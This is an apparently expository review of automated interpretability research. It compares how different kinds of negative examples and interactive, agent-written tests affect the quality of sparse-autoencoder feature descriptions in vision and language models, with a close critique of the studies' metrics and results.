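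The positives were also the images that activated each unit most strongly, and the negatives came from below its mean activation, so the explainer received no images in between. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much such images matter by setting each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top tenth of the images accounted for 31%. SAE features are inactive much more often, so this result may not fully apply to them.

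Images in the middle of a neuron's activation range can also show something quite different from its top images. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A grid of its top images would show winter sports, and the paired negatives would show the most similar scenes for which its activation is below average. Contrast might help the explainer decide between "skiing" and "snow", but neither grid would include the dogs.

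## Experiments that vary where the negatives come from

Bouanani and colleagues tested only one kind of negative, the most similar image with below-average activation, so their gain might have come from showing any negatives at all. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, compared four kinds of negative with no negatives. When GPT-4.1 was the explainer, similar real images made the labels worse than no negatives did, contrary to Bouanani and colleagues' result, while random images did not make them worse and usually improved them.

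### The images and the features

The researchers, from Microsoft Research, used three image collections. SynthFace contains computer-rendered faces and an exact record of attributes such as glasses, beards and lighting. Hancock contains patches from tissue slides of head and neck cancers, and BigEarthNet contains satellite images from ten European countries.

The vision model DINOv3 turned each face or satellite image into a single vector, and UNI2, a vision model specialised in tissue, did the same for the slides. SAEs with small dictionaries then split the vectors into 512 features, or 768 for tissue. About 20 features are active on each image, so the average face feature is active on about 4% of the faces.

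GPT-4.1 wrote labels for all three collections, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, wrote labels only for the faces. Under the contrastive prompts, the model had to name the one visual concept that the positives show and the negatives lack, and give reasons. Under the prompt without negatives, it had to name the one concept that all the images share.

### How the researchers obtained each kind of negative

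Random negatives are images with low activation, drawn without regard to what they show.

Nearest-neighbour negatives take two steps. The researchers start from the vector z of a positive image, on which the feature has activation a(z), and move it along the feature's direction v until the activation reaches a lower target a*:

z* = z + (a* − a(z)) v / ‖v‖²

This is called steering. It changes the vector only along v, so z* stands for an imaginary image that matches the original in everything except the concept. The second step finds the real image closest to z*, measuring closeness either by the cosine similarity of the vision model's vectors or by comparing the activations of all the features.

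The target a* is high because the researchers chose it to mirror the range from which they drew the positives. On faces, GPT-4.1 did best with positives from the top fifth of activations. The corresponding target is the 90th percentile of activations below the threshold, which most inactive images do not reach.

Meissen and colleagues made counterfactuals with an image generator that turns vectors back into pictures, which they call ConceptDecoder. They steered each starting vector once towards high activation and once towards low, and generated a picture from each result, so the positives in this condition are synthetic too. They used an existing generator for tissue and trained the ones for faces and satellite images. The training took about three and a half days on four A100 GPUs. The generators are imperfect. When the researchers regenerated test images without steering, the vectors of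 the new pictures had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.75 for faces and 0.84 for satellite images.

### How the label-quality score works

The score adapts the detection score from text to images. GPT-4.1 receives a label and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and decides for each image whether the concept is present. Comparing these answers with the activations gives precision P and recall R, and their harmonic mean is the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R).

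However, the published scores don't fit the usual F1 formula. A feature labelled "Old Wooden Interior Background" has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should lie between them. The values would make sense if the researchers averaged each measure over "present" and "absent". For example, if GPT-4.1 found the wooden interior in 10 of 100 activating images and none of 100 inactive ones, precision would be 1 for "present" and 100/190 = 0.53 for "absent", which averages 0.76. Recall would average 0.55 and F1 would average 0.44, almost exactly the published numbers.

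With equal numbers of active and inactive images, recall averaged in this way equals accuracy, and guessing scores about 50% on all three measures.

To check the method, the researchers also labelled 14 directions they had trained to detect known attributes in the faces. The true names of the attributes scored 88.2%. Labels written with counterfactuals scored 87.5%, and labels written with random negatives 85.2%. Some of the labels written with random negatives were wrong. The label for "red lipstick" was "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the label for "dark hair" was "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

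A wrong label can score well if its concept often occurs with the right one. Meissen and colleagues show that if a feature detects its true concept with an F1 of φ, and a share c of the images with either concept also have the other, the wrong label will score about cφ. For example, if a feature detects dark hair with an F1 of 0.9 and c is 0.8, the wrong label "no head coverings" would score 0.72. A correct label for an unreliable feature could also score 0.72.

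### Results with five kinds of prompt

The table gives the average F1 in percent.

| Negatives in the prompt | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, by image vector | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
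| Generated counterfactual | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random negatives are the only kind that never scored below the prompt without negatives. The gain is clear on faces and satellite images, but on tissue it is 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that chance could explain differences under 0.9 points on tissue, 0.6 on faces and 0.5 on satellite images. These limits account only for the random choice of test images, not for the draw of images in the prompt, which also affects the labels.

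With GPT-4.1, using nearest neighbours as negatives scored 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than using no negatives. These differences are too large to be noise in the scoring. Qwen's labels for faces improved by about six points with nearest neighbours, but by 14 with random images.

Counterfactuals gave the best labels for faces when GPT-4.1 was the explainer, but not when Qwen was. For tissue, they gave the worst labels. GPT-4.1 also scored all the labels, which may have favoured its own.

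Qwen's low score without negatives probably comes from labels that fit every face, such as "human face". This was the only condition in which average precision (57.9) was lower than average recall (61.5). For averages of this kind, that usually means the scorer gave the same answer on every image for many of the labels. Using random faces as negatives is enough to rule out such labels, as using random patients was in *Glyph*.

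The choice between random negatives and counterfactuals also matters less than the averages suggest. Of the 512 face features, 116 scored above 75% with both kinds, 60 only with random negatives, 54 only with counterfactuals, and 281, more than half, with neither. Taking the better label for each feature raises the average to 72.1%, which Meissen and colleagues read as a sign that the two kinds partly complement each other. But picking the better of two labels can never lower the score, and two separate draws of random negatives might give a similar gain.

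### Sample count, layout and extreme positives

Before comparing negatives, the researchers varied the rest of the prompt. Increasing the number of example images from one to 24 raised the score on every collection, from 48.2 to 60.9 on faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 on tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 on satellite images. Most of the gain came with the first four images.

Meissen and colleagues also tried four layouts: a grid for each set, one grid with a row for each set, pairs joined side by side, and separate images that alternate between positive and negative. Two grids worked best for faces (59.9, against 56.1 for separate images). Separate images worked best for tissue (69.6, against 67.9 for two grids) and for satellite images (71.1, against 69.4). They suggest that a grid makes faces easy to compare because eyes and hair are always in the same place, while tissue and landscapes aren't aligned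 in this way.

Choosing the strongest positives, as most labelling methods do, worked poorly outside the faces. The table compares images drawn at random from above a given activation percentile with the most extreme images, using GPT-4.1.

| Positives drawn from | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Above the 40th percentile | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
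| Above the 50th percentile | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Above the 80th percentile | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| The most extreme only | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

One reason is that the strongest activations in real data are often oddities. A feature for hypochromasia, which means unusually pale staining, may respond most strongly to an empty slide, which is pale but shows the explainer nothing about pale tissue. Extreme positives also tend to resemble one another, so the explainer has more accidental common properties to choose from. An earlier method that picks the most similar images among the strongest ones did no better than taking the extremes (63.5 on tissue and 64.5 on satellite images). The rendered faces contain no such oddities, which may be why strong positives worked there.

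These choices also interact. With two grids and positives from above the 40th percentile, tissue labels scored 69.9. The final comparison used the same range but with separate images, the layout that had done best on its own, and random negatives scored 68.4. This 1.5-point drop is larger than the gain from adding random negatives on tissue, so a different layout could have swapped the top two rows in the tissue column.

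### Local attributes and whole scenes

Meissen and colleagues attribute the results to the structure of the concepts. Glasses and hats are local additions to a face, so the counterfactual is clearly a normal face without them. Many concepts in tissue and satellite images involve the whole picture. They ask, for example, what the counterfactual of "open water" would be. A generator has to replace the water with something else, such as fields or a town, and the explainer will then see several differences at once.

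The explanation is plausible, but the three collections differ in much more than how local their concepts are. The tissue experiment used a different vision model, generator and layout. A poor generator could produce the same result by adding artefacts to one picture in each pair.

Some of the face features also fit the explanation badly. Using counterfactuals, GPT-4.1 produced the labels "Nighttime outdoor lighting" (95%), "Natural Mountainous Outdoor Setting" (92%) and "Warm yellow/orange colour cast" (89%). These labels describe properties of the whole picture and are among the best in the study. But they are hand-picked successes, so they do not show that counterfactuals beat random negatives on such concepts. A better test would sort the features of one collection into local and global ones and compare the kinds of negative within each group.

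The researchers suggest that nearest neighbours failed because pairs of real images that differ in only one respect are rare. Mill made a similar point about cases in nature. An explainer given images with several small differences may identify the wrong one.

How rare such images are depends on the collection. *ALMANACS* (2023), a test of whether explanations help predict a language model's answers, also retrieves nearest neighbours as counterfactuals. Its questions come from templates, so neighbouring questions differ in only one part of the text. The search returns only pairs for which the model's answers differ by more than 0.2 in probability. SynthFace could offer pairs of the same quality, since a renderer that stores each face as a list of settings can redraw it without the glasses.

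### The conflict with the photograph experiments

Bouanani and colleagues found that contrastive prompts with similar images significantly improved the labels of five out of six explainers, but Meissen and colleagues found that similar images made GPT-4.1's labels worse on all three collections. The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Bouanani and colleagues | Meissen and colleagues |
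|---|---|---|
| Negative | Image nearest to the positive, with activation below the unit's mean | Image nearest to a steered version of the positive; the search formula sets no limit on activation |
| Units | The 200 most active of 30,000 SAE features | All features of SAEs with 512 or 768 |
| Images | Everyday photographs | Faces, tissue, satellite images |
| Explainer | Six InternVL models | GPT-4.1, and Qwen3-VL for faces |
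| Instruction | Three concepts, at most four words each | One main concept, with reasons |
| Score | Correlation with activation on ordinary photographs | F1 on equal numbers of active and inactive images |

Neither team tested why the results differ, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

The one I find most convincing concerns the definition of a negative.

The "nearest" images in the second study may still activate the feature. Suppose a face with glasses has an activation of 5 on a glasses feature, and steering lowers it to 1. A real face without glasses has an activation of 0, but its other properties differ by 6, so its distance from the steered point is √(1² + 6²) ≈ 6.1. Another face with glasses has an activation of 5, but its other properties differ by only 3, so its distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5 and the search returns it as the negative. An explainer asked what the negatives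 lack would then have a reason not to answer "glasses". Bouanani and colleagues' rule excludes such an image because its activation is above the mean.

The size of the dictionaries could make this worse. A feature that is active on 4% of a collection of faces probably has many active images close to any positive. In the SAE that Bouanani and colleagues used, only 64 of 30,000 features (about 0.2%) are active at a time, although the 200 they studied are active more often or more strongly than most.

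Differences between the explainers may also matter. With nearest neighbours as negatives, GPT-4.1 and Qwen scored almost the same on faces, between 58.6 and 59.7. Without negatives, GPT-4.1 scored 62.0 and Qwen 52.9, so the negatives lowered GPT-4.1's score and raised Qwen's. The InternVL models may have had similarly low scores without negatives. But the largest InternVL3 model gained the most from contrast, which is evidence against the idea that only weak explainers benefit.

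The skin-lesion experiment of Bouanani and colleagues also counts against this idea. It used GPT-5.2 as the explainer and negatives that were extremely close to the positives, but the contrastive prompt did no harm. The evidence is weak because the experiment covered only 64 features, but it suggests that neither a strong explainer nor a uniform collection is enough to make similar negatives harmful.

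The wording of the prompts could have put close negatives at a disadvantage. For faces, Meissen and colleagues told the explainer to focus on the main concept and ignore small details, but the difference that matters between two nearly identical faces may well be a small detail. In the prompt for separate images, they asked for the most noticeable change between the two, which in a pair of similar satellite images could be the season or the light.

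Close negatives may also lead the explainer to write narrower labels, which a test with mostly dissimilar inactive images tends to undervalue. At first sight the results rule this out, because a narrower label should normally have higher precision, and precision fell along with recall. Under GPT-4.1, the vector-based neighbours lowered average precision from 66.3 to 64.7 on faces, from 71.6 to 65.5 on tissue and from 70.7 to 65.7 on satellite images, and recall fell by between 2 and 5 points. The neighbours chosen by feature activations had a similar effect.

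But these are averages over "present" and "absent", so they can fall while ordinary precision rises. Suppose a label fits 70 of 100 activating images and 20 of 100 inactive ones, and a narrower label fits 40 and 10. Ordinary precision rises from 70/90 = 0.78 to 40/50 = 0.80, but average precision falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and average recall from 0.75 to 0.65. The published numbers show that the labels matched the features less well overall, but not whether the labels became too narrow, too broad or simply wrong.

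A feature can also fail to activate on an image that shows its concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used language models to write texts that share the properties of a feature's activating examples. Many features with a clear meaning often failed to activate on these texts, though human raters confirmed that the texts resembled the originals. If image features behave the same way, the most similar inactive images will include some that show the concept, and showing them as negatives will steer the explainer away from the right answer. This could explain why hard negatives sometimes do harm. It does not explain the conflict between the studies, because the paper found that the problem grows with dictionary size, and the study in which hard negatives helped used the larger dictionary.

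### Other studies that compare negatives

Most work on text features uses one kind of negative and does not compare it with others. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a pipeline that shows the explainer the five scientific abstracts that activate a feature most and some random abstracts that do not activate it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that shows the explainer ten activating and ten non-activating documents and instructs it to name a property that only the activating documents have.

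*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), the HypotheSAEs paper, tests several schemes. The chosen scheme uses texts that activate the feature weakly as negatives, so both sets come from the feature's active range. GPT-4o sees ten texts of each kind and names a concept that separates them. It generates several labels this way, and the method keeps the one with the best F1 on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts. Some of the other schemes performed about as well.

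Weakly activating texts can serve as hard negatives without a similarity search, because a text that activates the feature a little is likely to be related to it. They are also false negatives if the aim is to describe everything that activates the feature. In HypotheSAEs, labels only have to predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and labels with a higher F1 predicted it better. F1 is measured with the same kind of negative as the prompt uses, so it cannot show that weakly activating texts make better negatives than random texts.

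A study of training favours near misses more clearly. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained a language model on wrong answers to science questions, drawn from the same question's multiple-choice options, from other science questions, or from unrelated tests. All three helped, but the plausible wrong answers from the same question helped most. This is only an analogy, because training changes the model's weights, unlike prompting. The training study's labels are also more reliable, since a wrong multiple-choice option is known to be wrong, whereas the nearest image to a steered vector may not be a negative at all.

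### An experiment that would decide

Meissen and colleagues could do the easiest check without an explainer, by running the vision model on the neighbours they retrieved and counting how many activate the feature. If a large share do, the poor results for nearest neighbours are weak evidence about hard negatives. If almost none do, the definition of a negative probably didn't cause the poor results.

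A full test would use the same features and the same positives throughout, and vary only the negatives:

- none, with extra positives so that the number of images stays the same
- random images on which the feature is off
- the image nearest to each positive on which the feature is off
- the image nearest to the steered vector, with no limit on activation
- the image nearest to the steered vector on which the feature is off

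If the last condition scores higher than the fourth, active neighbours were lowering the score. If both conditions that use the nearest inactive image still score below random negatives, close resemblance itself lowers the score, at least for that explainer and collection. Running the test with GPT-4.1 and an InternVL model, on both faces and everyday photographs, would show whether the explainer or the images reverse the result.

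Each label should be scored with both teams' metrics, with accuracy on active and inactive images reported separately. If similar negatives raise the correlation score and lower the F1 for the same labels, then the two studies' conflicting results come from how they scored the labels rather than from the labels themselves.

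## Interactive tests in which the explainer writes its own negatives

In the experiments on images, researchers chose the negatives before the explainer wrote anything, but an interactive method lets the explainer write its own. The explainer proposes a description, writes texts that should and should not activate the unit, runs them through the model, and revises the description based on the resulting activations. If it proposed "the word stop" for the "don't stop" feature, it can write "The bus stop is around the corner", find that the feature stays off, and narrow the description in the next round.

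In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 revise its explanations after testing them on counterexamples. The announcement lists this as one of three changes that raised scores, along with larger explainer models and a different activation function in the model under study, but gives no figure for the gain. OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form, test and revise hypotheses as an interpretability researcher does. Later systems, which researchers call agents, come closer to this because the language model also decides which tests to run.

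### Errors that written tests could correct

Before building an agent of this kind, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand how often ordinary descriptions fail. They worked in the Fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They examined the descriptions that Delphi had written from activating examples for the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2b. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activations in one or two short sentences, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

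Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed at least one of these criteria.

| Type of failure | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that leave out a paragraph-break pattern |
| Describes the input, although the feature is about the model's output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
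| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, for "temporal information in formal event announcements" |

With only 50 features tested, the true failure rate for this SAE could plausibly be from about 26% to 52%. The criteria are also strict, and the two researchers relied only on their own judgment in applying them.

Even a perfect contrastive method would have fixed at most nine of these 19 failures. Better negatives could help with the descriptions in the first row that are too broad, and perhaps with the two factual errors. They would not help with a feature about the model's next word, which needs evidence about outputs, or with an 89-word description, which needs to be shortened.

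### Four kinds of test

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, and has access to activations that Delphi collected on 30 million tokens of text. It can look up examples from any part of the activation range, retrieve similar texts that don't activate the feature, and score a draft description. The most useful tool, according to its builders, tests a hypothesis with newly written texts in four ways:

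- Positive tests are texts that should activate the feature.
- Negative tests are texts that should not.
- Contrastive pairs are two matched texts that differ only in the supposed concept.
- Break tests are edge cases that the agent writes to prove its current description wrong.

One feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos as negative tests, and the results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. The agent could write these sentences as soon as it suspected that "video" was too broad, whereas a corpus search could have found them only if the corpus contained them and the search ranked them highly.

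A contrastive pair for the same feature might be "The jury watched footage of the robbery" and "The jury watched a re-enactment of the robbery". The second sentence is a near miss in Winston's sense, written by the explainer for this test. A break test might use a sentence about an audio recording of a confession. If the feature activates on that sentence, the explanation "video evidence" is too narrow, and the sentence becomes a positive example.

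The agent improved some descriptions that Delphi had got wrong. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. The agent also found the paragraph-break pattern that Delphi had missed.

The agent often did worse in longer investigations. Some runs used 350,000 tokens, and early findings got lost among later ones. In several runs it reached a correct description partway through, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times without running any more tests, which raised its score by two points. Its descriptions consistently improved when it had a tool for saving notes and had to reread them before its final answer.

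### Equal scores and how to read them

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared the agent with Delphi and with human experts on 27 features. The experts were interpretability researchers who could use all of Neuronpedia's tools, including those for testing their own prompts and for steering (changing a feature's activation to see how the model's output changes). The table shows average scores on detection, fuzzing, and a third test that uses embeddings.

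| Method | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 83.8% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

Writing its own tests did not improve the agent's scores on average, and the experts, who could also test their own texts, scored far below both automated methods. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scores are flawed. More than 98% of a typical feature's activations are weaker than the top examples and much noisier. Someone who investigates these weaker activations carefully adds qualifications to the description, which make it harder for the scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, to apply.

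One feature provides strong evidence for this explanation. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' description, which covers "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The experts' description fits every text that Delphi's fits, so if the scorer had applied both correctly, the experts' could have scored lower only because of inactive texts containing "thus far" or "to date". Such texts would have to make up more than a third of the test to explain the gap. That is almost impossible, so the scorer must have misapplied the experts' description.

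Other low scores have different explanations. The experts described the feature about applications by the output it predicts, and their description scored 55% against Delphi's 85.5%. Detection tests whether a description predicts activations from the input, so it is the wrong test for a description of the output. On a third feature, the experts' description, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5%. If the scorer were merely confused, the score should be near 50%, so either the description was wrong or the scorer took it to mean something different. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description did well when people tested it by hand.

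The experts' descriptions may also have been worse than the experts believed. They wrote the descriptions to meet the project's five criteria, and the claim that these are better rests on the same criteria. However, OpenAI found in 2023 that human explanations of neurons scored better than GPT-4's. The results may differ because the experts were told to cover edge cases and effects on the output, which makes a description more complete but harder to use as a rule.

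The agent's result is similarly ambiguous. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be close to the highest score the SAE allows, because many features have no clean one-sentence description, but they call the evidence for this weak. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest possible score.

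The agent was also a poor test of what written negatives can do. As its builders revised its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's because that style scored well, and the two methods' scores for individual features ended up highly correlated (0.81). If the texts used for scoring included no hard negatives, a description that excluded music videos would have scored barely higher than one that didn't. Scoring would then have done little to favour a more precise description, even when the agent's own tests had led to one.

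### Larger gains in other agents

*SAGE* reports much better results for a similar loop. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes several descriptions. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature strongly, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another text. A final review can lead to more tests, up to three per description. GPT-5 is also prompted to include negative controls, and it can combine the surviving descriptions if the feature has several triggers.

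Most of the texts in this loop are predicted to activate the feature, but those that don't can serve as negatives. Neuronpedia had described one feature as responding to English contractions with "n't", but texts with "won't" and "don't" produced zero activation, so *SAGE* narrowed the description to "can't". For another feature, about locks in computer code that stop two processes from using the same data at once, GPT-5 deliberately wrote a negative: "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not activate, so the description could exclude ordinary locks.

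The experiments cover ten random features from each of four layers in three models, 120 in all. The baseline was a one-pass description in Neuronpedia's style, which GPT-5 also wrote from the same kind of examples. One measure, generative accuracy, is the share of sentences written from a description that activate the feature to at least half its maximum activation in the top examples. The other, predictive accuracy, is the simulation score on texts the explainer had not seen.

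Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain in generative accuracy is large, but the loop keeps descriptions from which GPT-5 can write activating texts, and generative accuracy tests whether a language model can do the same. Like similar tests in earlier sections, it cannot reveal a description that is too narrow. Predictive accuracy is fairer because its texts come from elsewhere. But those texts came from high, medium and low levels of activation, so the measure may give little weight to texts on which the feature is completely inactive.

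The paper also doesn't separate the effect of the tests from the rest of the method. Compared with the baseline, *SAGE* chooses from more descriptions, makes many more calls to GPT-5 and produces longer answers. The only ablation varies the number of initial descriptions. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with 5 descriptions, 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15. To isolate the effect of the written tests, one could keep the loop and the number of calls but replace the new texts with random ones from a corpus.

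*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which puts more weight on negatives. For each description, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It then ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. After each round, it finds the measures on which a description did worst and revises the description.

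The baseline was a description that the same language model wrote in one pass. InterpAgent revised it four times, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando recorded which of the five versions was best for each feature. One of the revisions was best for about 80% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and for 64% with GPT-4o mini. The researchers conclude that revision consistently improves on the one-pass description.

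However, four of the five candidates are revisions, so a revision would win 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good and their scores varied independently. The full results give the percentage of wins for each version.

| Explainer and layer | Features | One-pass description | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
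| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

For Gemini and Claude, the one-pass description won about 20% of the time, as it would if the winner were picked at random from the five candidates. For GPT-4o mini, it won more often than any single revision. Revision may still have helped. If the four revisions resemble one another, they tend to all beat the one-pass description or all lose to it, so a one-pass description of equal quality would win more than 20% of the time. A direct comparison between the one-pass description and the last revision would be easier to interpret.

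The ranking is also noisy. In InterpAgent's best-documented success, the first description of a feature mentioned only knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, while the revisions included the feature's response to informal French. Two of these revisions both describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but they got opposite results. The standardised difference in activation was 2.24 in the right direction on one set of test texts and 0.72 in the wrong direction on the other. The values vary between descriptions of the same feature, so each description was apparently tested on its own texts. A description can therefore rank higher because the model happened to write easier negatives for it.

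Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do not report a version of InterpAgent without the matched controls, so its results don't isolate the effect of the controls either. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a related loop for neurons with several meanings. The loop separates a neuron's activations into simple components, groups these by meaning, and uses measured activations to refine an explanation for each group. This could help with units such as the hypothetical neuron that responds to both months and knitting terms, where a single contrast between positives and negatives is misleading.

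### Counterexamples to supposed reasoning features

Written tests can also show that an existing interpretation is wrong, and the evidence for this use is better. Many researchers look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary text. The features with the largest differences may respond to reasoning, or only to words common in it, such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a later version of their falsification paper.

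They give a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to such cues. In their model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and g is random variation over k − 1 other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The SAE's sparsity penalty, with strength λ, reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose a = b = 1, there are 100 other directions, and λ = 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients are typically around 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero. By the theorem in the paper, no more than about 5% of their combined squared size is expected to survive. The model leaves out how SAEs learn their directions, so it shows only that a sparsity penalty can favour cues over the reasoning around them.

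The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, with the 100 most promising features in each. The first test inserted a few of a feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text, for example three single tokens or one sequence of three. In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. The lower end of this range includes weak effects, and each feature was judged by its strongest response to several kinds of insertion, which makes small chance effects more likely. In the 14 combinations for which the paper's main results give the full breakdown, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects, meaning that their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

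Features that passed this test went on to a search for counterexamples. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what a feature might respond to and wrote two kinds of text. Some contained the supposed pattern but no reasoning, and counted as false positives if they activated the feature to more than half of its highest value on the original reasoning texts. Others reworded texts that had activated the feature while keeping the reasoning, and counted as false negatives if activation stayed below 5% of that highest value. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three false positives and three false negatives.

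None of the 248 features in this search qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the model rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of a problem statement, as in "We are given". They activated on texts that contained these phrases but no reasoning.

Ma and colleagues set a strict standard, and a determined search over ten rounds might find exceptions to almost any description. Running the same search on features with well-established meanings would show how many of them pass. Gemini also made the final classification, and whether a paraphrase keeps the reasoning is partly a matter of judgement. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features found by this kind of comparison, since reasoning might be spread over many features.

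Even so, the results show that negatives taken from ordinary text can mislead. Reasoning and web pages differ in vocabulary and style as well as in content, so a feature can separate the two sets very well without responding to reasoning. Writing a text that has the style of reasoning but contains no reasoning directly tests which of the two the feature responds to.

### A targeted test with less natural text

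The main advantage of written negatives is that the explainer can write them to test its current description. If "event announcements" might be too broad, the explainer can write "The concert begins at eight" instead of waiting for a sample to include such a text. It also receives the text's true activation, so a text that still activates the feature isn't included in the prompt as a negative. Huang and colleagues similarly used written sentences to audit finished descriptions.

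The tests cover only what the explainer thinks to check, though, so one that never considers spelling will not write a test for it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that language models write less informative tests for features that are abstract or depend on context. When they tried InterpAgent on 14 neurons in a model trained on Python code, the written texts predicted activation correctly 75% of the time on average. Results were best for clear patterns, such as import statements, and worse for patterns that depend on context, such as return statements.

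Texts the explainer writes can also be unlike anything in the corpus. *SAGE* asks for simple test sentences of three to ten words in its final review, whereas Delphi's examples can be 256 tokens long. A feature for months in formal announcements might stay off on "The fair is in July" because the sentence is too short to sound formal. The explainer could then wrongly reject the right description. Contrastive pairs offer some protection, because a pair in which neither text activates the feature is no evidence about the difference between them. EleutherAI proposes editing real activating texts, which would take few resources and keep most of each text natural.

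A counterexample also doesn't show how common an error is. If a description fails only on sentences that nobody would write, correcting it may make it longer without making it more useful. Measuring how often the description fails still requires testing it on ordinary text.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or about $6,400 to $28,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. InterpAgent is much cheaper, at about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini and an estimated $0.12 with a more expensive model, but even with GPT-4o mini it costs about 30 times as much as a one-pass description. Running interactive tests on every feature is hard to justify when the scores barely improve. It makes more sense to run them on a feature that someone plans to rely on, or one whose one-pass description fails on hard negatives.

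## Features and explainers for which contrast does not help

Contrast can fail to help even when a researcher chooses the negatives carefully. A feature may matter mainly for its effect on the model's output, activate on several unrelated kinds of input, or stay inactive on inputs that clearly fit its description. The explainer may also be bad at inferring a rule from two sets of examples.

### Features that matter for their output

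A description can be right about when a feature activates and still leave out how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

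A contrastive prompt could pair these sentences with business news that does not activate the feature, and the explainer might narrow "business" to "competition between companies". That would describe the input better but still wouldn't mention war. The excerpts usually include the words after the active token, so they may contain a hint if "war" follows more often in the positives than in the negatives. But the model has not processed those words when the feature activates, so the pattern is only indirect evidence of what the feature does.

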